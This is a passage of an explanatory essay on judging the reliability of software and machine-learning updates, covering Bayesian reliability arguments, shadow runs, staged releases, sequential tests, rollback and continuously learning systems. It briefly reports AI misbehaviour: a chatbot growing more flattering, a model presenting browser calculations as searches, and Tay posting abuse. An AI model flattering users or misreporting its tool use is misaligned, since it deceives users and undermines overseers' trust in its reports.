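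The 95% means that a system worse than the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing every test, as Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. It does not mean that a system that passes is 95% likely to be good enough. Suppose 90 of every 100 systems submitted for testing are too unreliable. About 4 or 5 of those would pass by luck, along with the 10 good ones, so nearly a third of the systems that passed would be bad. To work out how likely a system is to be safe after it passes, one also needs an estimate of how likely it was to be safe before testing.

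### Starting again after every update

Strictly, evidence from the old version doesn't count. According to Salako and colleagues, IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, allows past operation as evidence only if the record comes from an identical system under identical conditions of use. This is because the rule of three treats past uses as a sample from the same process that will produce future ones, which is no longer true after a change. Under this condition, the count of past uses restarts at zero with every weekly update.

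Salako and colleagues suggest that discarding the old version's record could reasonably be called "too Draconian". They accept that a small change can ruin a system's reliability, but this is rare, so the old record is still relevant, if a little less than before. It is hard to work out how much less. In *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) also consider it unaffordable to repeat a large programme of road tests for each new version of a self-driving car.

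Other rules already allow some comparison with the past. French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe as it was before, and American regulators can approve a medical device because it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, cite both examples, but found that nobody had worked out formally what such a comparison lets an assessor conclude. (An assessor is the person who judges whether a system is safe enough.)

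The belief that small changes rarely do great harm comes mostly from experience with conventional systems, and it should be applied to learned models with care. In the seed experiments described earlier, retraining hardly changed the overall error rate on ordinary inputs but moved the errors to different cases. An old version's record may therefore be a fair guide to how often a retrained model will fail in ordinary conditions, but not to whether it will fail in a specific unusual case, such as a child in fog.

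### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference combines a record of use with what an assessor believed beforehand. Normally the assessor must supply a prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate. Hardly anyone has evidence detailed enough to justify one, and a prior chosen for mathematical convenience can make the result too optimistic. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that evidence supports. The method then finds the lowest confidence that any prior distribution fitting those beliefs would give.

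Suppose the target is again a failure rate of at most 1 in 100,000. The developers aimed for 1 in a million, and the assessor is 90% sure they achieved it, because most similar projects have. The assessor states no other beliefs about the failure rate.

The next step is to find the worst distribution that fits this belief. The 90% goes at exactly 1 in a million, the highest failure rate it allows. The other 10% goes just above the target of 1 in 100,000, because a clean record would rule out a system that failed once in a hundred uses, but a system that only just misses the target is much harder to detect.

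The assessor then updates the odds. They start at 9 to 1 that the system meets the target. After n uses without a failure, Bayes' theorem multiplies them by the probability of such a record at the good rate, divided by its probability at the bad rate:

odds = 9 × (1 − 0.000001)^n ÷ (1 − 0.00001)^n

After 50,000 uses, the odds are about 14 to 1, or 93%. They reach 19 to 1, or 95%, after about 83,000 uses, which takes 12 days instead of six weeks.

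Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied the method to self-driving cars, because road tests alone would take an infeasible number of miles. In an example that Salako and colleagues take from that work, an assessor is 90% sure before the tests that a car has at most one fatal event in 10 billion miles. The assessor then needs 75.5 million miles without a fatality to be 95% sure that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, whose rate is rounded to one in 100 million. The rule of three would require 300 million miles. The lower figure depends on the assessor starting out 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, which no feasible amount of test driving could show.

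The result is therefore only as conservative as the beliefs behind it, so if the 90% figure is too optimistic, the result will be too. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) describe the conservatism as relative rather than absolute, because the worst-case distribution depends on the stated beliefs, the observations, the statistical model and the claim being assessed.

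### What the old version's record can guarantee

Littlewood and colleagues extend the method to two versions. Their typical case is a nuclear power station that replaces the software for shutting down its reactor. The assessor knows a lot about the old system from years of use, and has some confidence that the new one is no worse.

A simple bound follows from these two beliefs. Suppose the assessor is 95% sure that the old version meets the target, and 90% sure that the new version is no worse than the old. Imagine 100 equally likely possibilities. The old version misses the target in 5 of them, and the new version is worse than the old in 10. If these don't overlap, 15 possibilities have something wrong with them. In the remaining 85, the old version meets the target and the new one is at least as good, so the new one must meet it too:

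0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85

The two beliefs guarantee only 85% confidence in the new version. The true figure could be higher, because a version that is slightly worse than a very good one may still meet the target. But the assessor would need further evidence to claim more.

With frequent updates, the doubts add up. If each update is 90% likely to be no worse than the version before it, a guarantee that starts at 95% falls to 75% after the second update and to nothing after the tenth. Even at 99% for each update, a year of weekly releases would lower it to 43%. These figures assume the worst case, in which the doubts about different updates never overlap, but the assessor cannot rule that case out from the stated beliefs. A developer that relies on the old record therefore has to renew it periodically by leaving one version in use long enough to build up a new record.

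Littlewood and colleagues also calculate the expected failure rate, meaning the chance that the next use fails, given all the assessor's doubts. In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 uses, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The worst-case expected rate for the new system is 11%, because these beliefs leave open an 11% chance that it fails every time. Ten successful tests reduce the figure to 0.5%, and a thousand reduce it to just over 0.1%.

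Those first few uses carry the most risk, and a second argument can limit it. Strigini (2025) recommends a backup claim, a weaker limit on the failure rate that would still hold if the main claim were wrong. If an independent argument established that the new system's failure rate was at most 1 in 100 demands, the 11% would fall to 0.2% before any testing. The backup stops helping after a few hundred clean uses, because they already make failure rates above 1 in 100 unlikely.

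The expected failure rate in this example never falls below 0.1%, however many tests the new system passes, because "no worse" allows the new version to be exactly as bad as the old one, and the old one may fail at a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 demands. To justify a lower expected rate, the assessor needs reason to believe that the old system might be much better than its limit, or even free of faults. That can be reasonable for a short shutdown program, but not for a pedestrian detector.

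Giving the old version's record cautious credit can even require more testing than ignoring it. In another of their examples, the assessor has a complete prior distribution for the old system and is 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The assessor needs 100,000 successful runs to support a failure rate of 1.14 in 10,000, but the classical formula, which uses no earlier record, needs only about 40,000 to support that rate with 99% confidence. If the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse, 100,000 runs count as much as 175,000. The comparison with the classical formula is rough, because one method gives an expected rate and the other an upper limit, but it suggests that the old record saves much testing only when the assessor is almost certain that the new system is no worse.

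Littlewood and colleagues show that it is optimistic to use beliefs about the old system as the prior for the new one and then update them with the new system's tests, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is at least as good. Suppose the old system might fail once in 10 demands. This method gives the new system the same possible failure rate, which a few successful tests would rule out. But the new system might instead be improved just enough to fail once in 10,000 demands, which is much harder to detect. With the prior from their example of certainty, the method gives an expected failure rate of about 0.9 in 100,000 after 100,000 successful runs. The conservative figure is 2.6 in 100,000, nearly three times as high.

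### When a longer record lowers confidence

Salako and colleagues found that a longer clean record for the old version can lower confidence in the new one. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that an update is no worse than the version it replaces. This leaves a 5% chance that it is worse, without specifying under what conditions. The worst case may be that the old version is almost perfect and the new one just misses the target.

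In a simplified example, there is a 95% chance of a good case, in which both versions fail once in a million uses. There is a 5% chance of a bad case, in which the old version practically never fails and the new one fails slightly more than once in 100,000 uses. The old version is practically certain to complete a million uses without failing in the bad case, but has only a 37% chance of doing so in the good case. A million uses without failure therefore make the bad case more likely and lower confidence in the new version from 95% to 87%. After three million, confidence falls to 49%.

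In Salako and colleagues' calculations for self-driving cars, which start from similar beliefs, confidence in the new version was highest when the old one had driven roughly 500 million miles without a fatality. Further fatality-free miles lowered it. They expect readers to object, rightly, that experience would not normally support such a belief, but the assessor's stated beliefs did not rule it out.

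Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues remove the paradox with a stronger claim, which they call unconditional improvement. The assessor must be, say, 90% sure that the new version is no worse, whatever the old version's true failure rate is. Evidence that the old version is excellent can no longer count against the new one, and confidence rises steadily as the old version's record grows.

Even so, the old record cannot raise confidence in the new version above that 90%. If the old version had an endless clean record, the odds on the new one would start at 9 to 1 and grow with its own use. With the target and goal from the earlier example, the calculation gives the same result, 93% after the first week and 95% after 83,000 uses. With weekly updates, each version would reach 93% before the next one replaced it. That is much better than starting again, but it depends almost entirely on how the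 assessor arrived at the 90%.

### Independent uses and unchanged conditions

The calculations so far assume that uses are independent, but failures often come in clusters. A car that drives into fog may misread hundreds of images in a row, and a chatbot may go wrong throughout a long conversation. Salako and Zhao model clustering with one extra number, the probability that a failure is followed by another. If this probability is 90%, failures come in runs of ten on average, and 300,000 clean uses count as only about 30,000 independent ones. The rule of three then supports a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. If every failure were followed by another, the 300,000 uses would count as no more than one.

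An assessor seldom knows how strongly failures cluster, and a record with no failures gives little help in finding out. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reports that a perfect record sometimes gives less confidence than one with a few failures, presumably because scattered failures are a sign that the uses vary. It also reports that testing is futile if the assessor starts with too little confidence in the system, since good results would eventually lower that confidence further. A practical precaution is to count each whole journey or conversation as a single use, which shortens the record but makes it easier to defend the assumption that uses are independent.

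The calculations also assume that the conditions of use stay the same. Littlewood and colleagues point out that the mathematics for a new version in familiar conditions also works for a familiar version in new ones. The assessor then needs reason to believe that the new conditions are no harder than the old. Their example of getting this wrong is the Ariane 5 rocket, which failed on its first flight in 1996. It reused a navigation unit that had worked well on Ariane 4, but subjected it to different conditions.

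A learning system can be updated while its inputs are drifting. If the assessor is also only 95% sure that this year's conditions are no harder than last year's, the guarantee in the simple bound falls from 85% to 80%.

Testing the old version in harder conditions than normal use can be an advantage, because the record then overestimates the failure rate in use. Suppose a pedestrian detector fails in 1 of 1,000 encounters at night and 1 of 100,000 by day. If half the test encounters are at night, it fails about 5 times in 10,000. In normal use, with one encounter in ten at night, it fails about once in 10,000. Salako and colleagues give two conditions for this argument. The failure rate for each type of encounter must be the same in testing as in use, and the testers must have identified the harder types correctly. Retraining can undermine the second condition, because different types of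 encounter may be harder for the new model.

### Grounds for "no worse"

Littlewood and colleagues knew of no one who had quantified the belief that a new system is no worse than the old one, although people in several industries rely on this belief. The 90% in these examples is made up, and a developer would have to justify its own figure.

The best justification comes from the design. If engineers add an independent monitor that can stop a dangerous action but cannot cause one, the new system can fail only where the old one would also have failed. Its failure rate therefore cannot be higher, whatever the old rate was, as unconditional improvement requires. Some doubt remains because the monitor might interfere with the rest of the system in an unforeseen way. A developer could do the same with a learned model by keeping the old pedestrian detector and adding a new one that can only apply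 the brakes. The car would still detect every pedestrian it used to detect, but it would brake unnecessarily more often, which can also cause accidents.

This justification no longer holds when a retrained detector replaces the old one. Negative flips are failures that the old version did not have. They don't prove that the new version is worse, since it may have fixed more errors than it introduced. But whether it is worse now depends on the balance between the two, which a test before release cannot measure for rare failures. If both versions fail about once in 100,000 uses, a comparison on 10,000 cases will probably contain no failures. A clear gain on common errors is only weak evidence about rare ones, because the update may have reduced common errors while adding rare ones.

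Programmers who correct a fault succeed more often than they make matters worse, so Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% as a cautious level of confidence that an ordinary correction leaves the software no worse. Combined with 95% confidence in the old version, that guarantees only 45% confidence in the new one. A developer could use the history of its own updates to justify a figure higher than 50%. If 30 past updates were all no worse than the versions they replaced, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 10% of updates are harmful, which would justify 90%. Justifying 99% would take 300 updates. The updates would also have to be alike, and changing a threshold is very different from completely retraining a model.

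But the developer has to know that each of those 30 updates was no worse. With weekly releases, no version stays in use long enough to measure its rate of rare failures, so the developer can confirm from the history only that none was obviously bad. Pooling the records of all 30 versions would give 1.5 million uses, and if there were no failures among them, the average failure rate was probably below 2 in a million. That is good evidence of the developer's usual standard and a reasonable basis for a prior belief about the next version. But one version could have been many times worse than the average without producing a failure in its single week of use.

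Updating less of the system avoids part of the problem. If the pedestrian detector stays locked while the route planner changes every week, the detector can collect its 300,000 uses in six weeks, and its record counts even under the strict rule. But this works only if the other updates don't change the images the detector receives or what the car does with its output, which is easy to get wrong, as Waymo's school-bus fault showed.

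## Releasing an update in stages, watching it and withdrawing it

A staged release lets developers build a record of how a new version performs in use while few people depend on it. They first run it in the background, then give it to a small share of users or machines, widen that share at set checkpoints, and keep watching after full release. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends similar stages for every change, including new hardware and software for running a model.

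### The shadow run

In a shadow run, the new version receives the same live inputs as the old one, but only the old version's outputs are used. Engineers record and compare both sets of outputs. The new version can process all the live inputs from the first day because its wrong answers harm nobody. Uber does shadow runs for over 75% of its critical online uses of machine learning, according to its *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety*.

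Shadow runs can expose unsuspected differences between test data and live data. In medicine they are called silent trials, and *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model examines ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which children will need surgery for a blockage. Its AUC was 0.90 on held-out images but 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than chance, because it classed every kidney as blocked.

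The team first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had the blockage on the right side. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney barely helped. The main cause was the file format. The training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, so more testing on the original images would not have revealed the problem. When the team converted the new images to JPEGs, the AUC rose to about 0.85. It reached about 0.91 in a second silent trial, after the team had also retrained the model on data from the first trial.

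*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) compares shadow runs with isolated tests for software that controls embodied agents, such as robots. Of the regressions the two methods found, 40% appeared only in the shadow runs. Isolated tests missed every case in which the new version became unstable when retrying a failed action, because the instability depended on live timing. The percentage would differ for other systems and kinds of fault.

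A shadow run cannot show how people react to the new version, such as whether clinicians come to rely on it too much, because nobody sees its answers. It also cannot show what would have followed had the new version acted differently from the old one. If the new pedestrian detector would have made the car brake where the old one let it drive on, the recording does not show what the car behind would have done. The shadow version must have no way to act, or a payment system tested this way could charge customers twice. Google's *Canarying Releases* adds that the two versions may affect each other through shared parts. If they share a store of recent results, the new version may look fast only because the old one has just fetched the same data.

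Conversations are difficult to shadow because each answer changes what the user writes next. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a substitute. The company takes recent conversations with an old model, removes the old model's last answer, and has the new model write another. Automated graders count how often the new answers show each of 20 kinds of bad behaviour, and the company compares these forecast rates with the rates in real conversations after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations. Its forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15.

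That accuracy is useful, but Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found that the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming nothing would change. The forecasts were closer than that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, which matter most in an update. One forecast, of how often a model would use its web browser as a calculator and present this as a search, was 21 times too low. The team blames this mainly on differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. OpenAI also warns that the method cannot measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and that users may change what they ask once they have the new model.

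Shadow runs take time, especially when the correct answers arrive late. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that ranked people by their risk of becoming homeless and listed the top 100. It ran in shadow for a year, and 22 of those listed used homelessness services in that time. The model would have directed help to 17 people whom the existing process missed. The example shows that waiting for evidence can also harm people, although helping those 17 might have meant turning others away if money for rental assistance was limited.

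The developer can move the new version to live use once it has run without technical faults through a full cycle of normal use, such as a week, and meets the release criteria on a checked sample of live cases. Frequent disagreement with the old version is not enough reason to stop. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) points out that after a sharp change in the world, a correct new model disagrees with an outdated one on nearly every case. The paper's automatic procedure treats disagreement as a fault only if the new model also gives the same answer to every case while the old model's answers still vary.

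### Releasing to a small share

Software engineers call the first live stage a canary release, after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. Suppose a system has 1 million uses a day and its developer sends 1% of them, or 10,000 a day, to the new version. Suppose also that the old version fails once in 10,000 uses and the new one three times. In a week, the new version has about 21 failures where the old one would have had 7. A version as good as the old one would have 21 or more failures in less than one week in 10,000. A single day is less informative. The new version averages three failures a day, but even a version as good as the old one would have three or more on about 8% of days.

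The team has to count failures separately for each version. Across the whole system, the fault raises the daily total only from about 100 to 102, which nobody would notice because the total normally varies by about 10 either way. In an example from Google, a version that fails 20% of requests receives 5% of the traffic, so the overall error rate is only 1%.

The old and new versions should run at the same time on randomly chosen users. Comparing the new version with the old one's results from the week before is unreliable, because users and conditions change from day to day. Employees and volunteers are a sensible first group because they tolerate faults and report them, but they may use the system differently from everyone else. Each user should normally stay with one version, since an answer from the new version can change what the user asks next.

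Comparing the new version with the old one will not reveal a problem that affects both. Google's automatic tool, for example, checks whether the new version is meaningfully worse than the old one, but not whether either is healthy (ACM Queue, 2018). The developer therefore also needs a fixed minimum standard. In Sadeghian and colleagues' procedure, a new model must do at least as well as a program that always gives the most common answer, however badly the old model is doing.

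Running an update on a small share of uses reveals little about rare failures. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million failure-free uses, or 300 days at 10,000 a day. The first stage can show that the update has not made common failures much more frequent, but the developer has to widen the release without knowing the rate of the rarest ones.

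### Checking the results repeatedly

A team wants to stop a bad release as soon as possible, so it checks the results often. An ordinary statistical test with a 5% threshold has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the team runs it once. Each further check is another chance for random variation to cause a false alarm. If the team tests all the data so far at the end of each day for ten days and stops at the first alarm, the chance of withdrawing a harmless update is about 19%.

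In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, a study at Netflix, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) measured how often repeated testing raises false alarms. They simulated 100 releases with no difference between the versions and tested after every new pair of measurements, up to 5,000 from each version. Two standard tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the releases. A sequential test, which limits the total chance of a false alarm however often anyone checks, raised none.

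The Netflix test compares whole distributions instead of averages. To compare the delay between pressing play and the start of a film, it draws a curve for each version showing the share of films that started within each length of time. It draws a band around each curve to allow for chance, and raises an alarm if the bands don't overlap at some point along the curves. This can detect a slowdown that affects only people with poor connections and might not show up in the average.

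The correction for repeated checks is to make the bands wider. With n measurements and a chance α that the true curve leaves its band, the band extends this far above and below the measured curve:

one planned check: √(ln(2/α) ÷ 2n)

any number of checks: 0.85 × √((ln(ln(n) + 1) + 0.8 × ln(1612/α)) ÷ n)

Each version's band uses an α of 2.5%, which limits false alarms to 5% in total. With 1,000 measurements, the band extends 4.7 percentage points each way for one check and 8.9 for repeated checks. The sequential test needs nearly four times as many measurements to make its bands as narrow, but it can stop early when the difference is large. In one real release, it detected longer delays after about 65 seconds. In another, it measured the time between successful starts and took 11 seconds to detect a fault that prevented playback. Lindon and colleagues estimate that their earlier method would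 have taken 30 minutes or more.

The method's developers chose these two successes, which come from a company with an enormous number of users. Tests take much longer when the events they count arrive slowly. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) shows that engineers can shorten sequential tests by adjusting for known differences between the users or devices in each group, which removes some of the random variation.

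Counting failures needs no special formula. In the example of 10,000 uses a day, the team could decide beforehand to withdraw the update as soon as it fails 14 times within the week. If the new version is as good as the old, the chance of reaching 14 is about 1.3%. Checking every minute does not raise that chance, because a count never falls. If the failure rate has tripled, the team will withdraw the update about 96% of the time, after about five days on average. But the 1.3% applies to each week, so a team that restarts the count every week for a year has about an even chance of at least one false alarm.

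Some false alarms are acceptable when the update is easy to roll back and a missed fault could injure someone. Too many make engineers search for faults that do not exist and eventually ignore the alarms.

### Widening the release

At each checkpoint, the developer can widen the release, keep it at its present size or withdraw it. The table continues the example of 1 million uses a day.

| Share on the new version | Uses a day | Extra failures a day if the rate triples | Failure-free days to show a rate below 1 in a million |
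|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 2 | 300 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 20 | 30 |
| 50% | 500,000 | 100 | 6 |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 200 | 3 |

Finding a fault takes about the same number of uses at any stage. The 70,000 uses that produce 21 failures take a week when 1% of uses go to the update, and less than two hours at full release. Starting with a small share prevents harm mainly because developers are slow to recognise failures, which continue in the meantime. If reports arrive two days late, about 600 failures occur at full release before the first report, but only 6 at 1%. Stages can therefore be short for faults that are noticed quickly, such as crashes, but need to last much longer for bad advice or missed diagnoses, which take longer to notice.

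A wider release also reveals faults that affect smaller groups. If one user in 1,000 speaks a certain dialect, the new version receives 10 of that group's uses a day at 1% and 100 a day at 10%. Problems caused by heavy load, and effects on other systems, may appear only when the new version handles a large share of use. Google suggests relying on clear signs such as crashes in the first stage and adding less obvious measures as the release grows.

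*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) describes widening a release either on a fixed timetable or according to the estimated risk. A timetable is easier to understand, but the release may widen before the conditions that matter have occurred. For example, a week of clear weather does not test a pedestrian detector in fog. A better checkpoint would require a minimum number of encounters in fog and at night as well as a minimum number of days.

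The developer also has to decide beforehand what to do if the evidence is unclear. In Sadeghian and colleagues' procedure, the new model first receives 20% of cases and then all of them, while the old one keeps running in shadow. The new model replaces the old one permanently only if it wins clearly enough on the cases where exactly one of them is right. Otherwise the old model returns. The old model also returns if the correct answers do not arrive before a deadline, so a broken data supply cannot let an untested model through. Each stage has to wait for those answers, which arrive 800 cases late in the procedure's standard settings, and the two waits lengthen the whole cycle from 4,790 cases to 6,390.

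Their experiments also provide evidence against staging. When retraining was counted as no worse than one wrong prediction, removing the staged test improved the overall result on 11 of the 13 data streams. Delaying better models did more harm than the test prevented. The calculation gives every error the same weight, so it applies better to product recommendations than to brakes. If errors do little harm and models are quick to retrain, a developer may reasonably use a very short stage or none.

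Full release is the only stage that quickly produces evidence about rare failures, but it removes the comparison group. The developer can keep one by leaving a random 1% of users on the old version. If the update improves safety, the developer should soon give it to those users too, because they are still exposed to the faults it corrects.

### Monitoring when correct answers are late or missing

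All these calculations assume that somebody can tell when the system has failed. A bank may learn of a fraud only when a customer reads a statement weeks later, and perhaps nobody will ever check most of a chatbot's answers. According to *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), measuring a decline without correct answers is impossible unless one makes further assumptions. For example, if criminals start to buy gift cards with stolen card details, their purchases may look exactly like honest ones, so the right answers change while the inputs stay the same.

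Drift measures compare recent inputs or outputs with those from an earlier period. Uber checks for missing values and for changes in inputs and in the spread of its models' scores, and its system can block a new version automatically. Uber reports that regressions used to last for days and that it now notices them within hours. These checks work well for detecting broken data feeds, but inputs can also change harmlessly. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) notes that many methods raise false alarms in such cases, and proposes tracking disagreement between models instead. This method, too, can be relied on only under certain assumptions about how the data change.

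A substitute indicator is an early result that tends to go with the one that matters. *AI as an intervention* recommends using such indicators in silent trials in medicine. The indicator might be whether doctors move a patient to intensive care the next day for a sepsis model, or sudden braking for a car. It can improve while the real result gets worse, as users' approval did when GPT-4o became more flattering. The developer therefore needs to compare the indicator with the real results whenever they arrive, and again after each update, because the update may have changed their relationship.

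User reports can reveal faults that nobody thought to measure, but their number depends partly on how easy it is to complain and whether the fault has been in the news. Each report should record which version the person was using, so that the team can compare versions. People cannot report failures that they do not recognise, such as when a model fails to give a patient a warning.

The developer can also pay people to check a random sample of cases. If they check 1,000 of the 7 million uses in a week, they should find about 10 examples of a fault that affects 1% of cases. They have a 74% chance of finding no examples of a fault that affects 3 in 10,000. The developer can find more faults by adding cases in which the model was unsure or the two versions disagreed, but it should estimate the overall failure rate only from the random sample, or correct for how it chose the added cases.

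Monitoring after release involves more repeated checks than the release itself, so it also needs protection against false alarms. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) develops a sequential test that raises an alarm when a model's error has risen by more than an accepted amount, but not when the data changes without causing such a rise. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how healthcare organisations monitor and retire their models, although regulators expect manufacturers to monitor medical devices in use.

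### Rollback

Rollback means withdrawing an update and restoring the previous version. The developer should decide what will trigger a rollback before release, along with the release criteria. Clear signs of a problem can trigger one automatically. Uber's system, for example, returns to the last good version if errors, delays or processor load exceed set limits. Less clear signs, such as a series of odd complaints, should be judged by a named person with the authority to stop the release at any hour.

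Restoring the old model may not restore the old behaviour. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) explains that a model may depend on particular definitions of its inputs, and on search indexes or data conversions that the update also changed. If the update switched distances from miles to kilometres, the old model would read 10 kilometres as 10 miles. The developer therefore has to store and restore the model together with everything it depends on. The only good evidence that this works is a rehearsal in which the team returns some machines to the old version, times the process and checks the results. For cars, the rehearsal should include vehicles that have been parked without a connection.

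Even a successful rollback undoes the update's improvements. If an update fixed 500 errors and introduced 300, withdrawing it removes the 300 and brings back the 500. That can be right if the 300 are more dangerous, but it is a regression for users who had come to rely on the corrections. The developer can sometimes withdraw the update only for the group or conditions affected by the new errors.

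Rollback also does not help if the fault lies in the incoming data, because the old model receives the same data. After such a fault, Sadeghian and colleagues' procedure blocks retraining until the data have been clean for some time, so that the next model does not learn from bad data. It uses a different waiting period when the new model was just worse. In the experiment meant to show the value of rollback after data corruption, the procedure withdrew models but did worse overall than simpler methods that only retrained.

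Rollback leaves behind the data that the update influenced, as well as any harm already done. The developer should mark those records so that the next model does not learn to repeat mistakes such as honest payments recorded as fraud. People and other software may also have adapted to the withdrawn version, for instance by dropping a manual check it seemed to make unnecessary. Those people, and whoever maintains the software, need to know that the old version is back and which of its faults have returned.

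### Experimenting on people who have not agreed to it

A staged release is an experiment. The developer gives randomly chosen people a version that might be worse and compares what happens to them with what happens to everyone else. Most of them have not knowingly agreed to take part. Users may have accepted terms that mention testing, but an update can also affect people who haven't agreed to any terms, such as a pedestrian in front of an updated car.

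Releasing an update in stages exposes far fewer people to its uncertain effects than releasing it to everyone at once, and leaves some people on the old version for comparison. These are good reasons to prefer a staged release to an immediate full one, but they do not justify releasing the update at all, because the developer could keep the old version. People harmed by the old version's known faults have not agreed to that either, so the case for a staged release depends on having good reason to expect the new version to be at least as good for the people who receive it. Improving a pedestrian detector can meet that condition, but testing whether a more flattering chatbot keeps lonely people talking for longer does not.

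Shadow runs avoid most of the problem. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British trial in which no radiologist or other clinician saw the system's output. Because the output could not affect care, hospital authorities could approve the trial as an evaluation of their service. In the United States, such studies typically qualify for a faster ethics review, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*. People may still object to the use of their data. OpenAI limited its simulations of ChatGPT to conversations from users who allow the company to use their data to improve models.

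In live stages, the developer can start with volunteers, tell them what has changed and let them return to the old version. This respects the volunteers' choice, but drivers who volunteer cannot consent for pedestrians. When people cannot refuse the risk, an independent body, such as a hospital's ethics board or a city authority, can judge whether the trial is acceptable. The developer should also compensate anyone the update harms, and should not decide where to release it first based on which district's residents are least likely to complain.

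### When staging is unsuitable

Releasing an update to a small share of live use first limits the number of failures, but this helps little if a single failure would be catastrophic. Google's method for calculating the risk of a canary release covers interruptions to a service and expressly leaves out incidents such as data leaks, which a rollback cannot undo. The developer of software that shuts down a nuclear reactor, or of an agent that could delete a company's only backups, cannot wait for a live failure to reveal a fault. The developer can still do a shadow run, or design the system so that the new version can only add a safe action to those of the old one. If the evidence available before release is too weak to justify the first live use, restricting that use to 1% does not make it acceptable.

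Staging also relies on failures in the first stage resembling later ones, and an adversary can make them differ. An input that fools a fraud detector might occur once in 10 million ordinary payments, so it would probably not appear in a month-long first stage that handles 10,000 payments a day. After full release, a criminal who has found it can send it thousands of times. Attackers can also abuse the rollback rules by flooding the first stage with strange inputs until the developer restores an older version that they know how to beat. The developer needs people to attack the new version deliberately before release, because a first stage with few failures is not evidence that the version will resist attack.

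Releasing an update slowly can be dangerous when it closes a security hole, because everyone still on the old version remains exposed. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a product that detects attacks on language models and has two release routes. Signatures, which describe particular attacks, can go out rapidly, while new versions of the other detection components run in shadow before customers are gradually moved to them. Updates on the fast route still need a brief test on real machines. CrowdStrike's faulty file went out by a similar fast route, and a few minutes of testing on the company's own Windows computers would probably have revealed the crash.

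## Testing systems that keep learning while in use

Staged release, rollback and case-by-case comparison all need a finished version that the developer can test and, if necessary, restore. A system that keeps learning while in use has no such version unless the developer creates one.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known cautionary example. Microsoft put it on Twitter in March 2016 for research on conversation, and said on Tay's website that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* (2016), Tay was posting racist and sexist abuse within 24 hours, and Microsoft took it offline. The company apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). It is unclear how much of the abuse came from lasting changes to the model and how much from replies to the conversation at hand. In either case, tests before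 the launch could only show how Tay behaved before the public began to influence it.

If a pedestrian detector adjusts itself after every journey, a test on Monday is evidence only about Monday's model. By Friday, a thousand cars that learn separately have a thousand different models, none of which stays unchanged long enough to build up a useful track record. After an accident, engineers can examine the model that caused it only if the car saved a copy. Any approval given before use, including the legal review of a weapon, is likewise based on a model that later changes. *Navigating regulatory and policy challenges for AI enabled combination devices* warns that a medical device that keeps learning may produce different outputs from those the regulator reviewed.

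### A model retrained several times a day

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in language models. One of them, Composer, is an agent that edits files and runs commands for a programmer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor retrains Composer on its users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) from use of the current version. It turns the users' reactions into rewards and uses these to adjust the model's parameters. It then runs the new version on its test suites and releases it if it finds no significant regressions.

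Cursor releases versions this quickly because its training method works best on data from the current version of the model. Cursor first used the method on Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and that Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step. In two hours, a version would handle about 33 million requests. If none of them failed, the rule of three would put its failure rate below about 1 in 11 million.

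Cursor therefore has plenty of uses to learn from, but some failures take far longer than two hours to recognise. A programmer rejects a clumsy suggestion at once, whereas a security hole in an accepted suggestion might stay hidden for months. By then, Cursor could have released hundreds of newer versions.

Composer did modestly better in an A/B test, where its edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. Both measures are probably close to the user reactions that Cursor rewards in training, so they are weak evidence about anything users do not react to.

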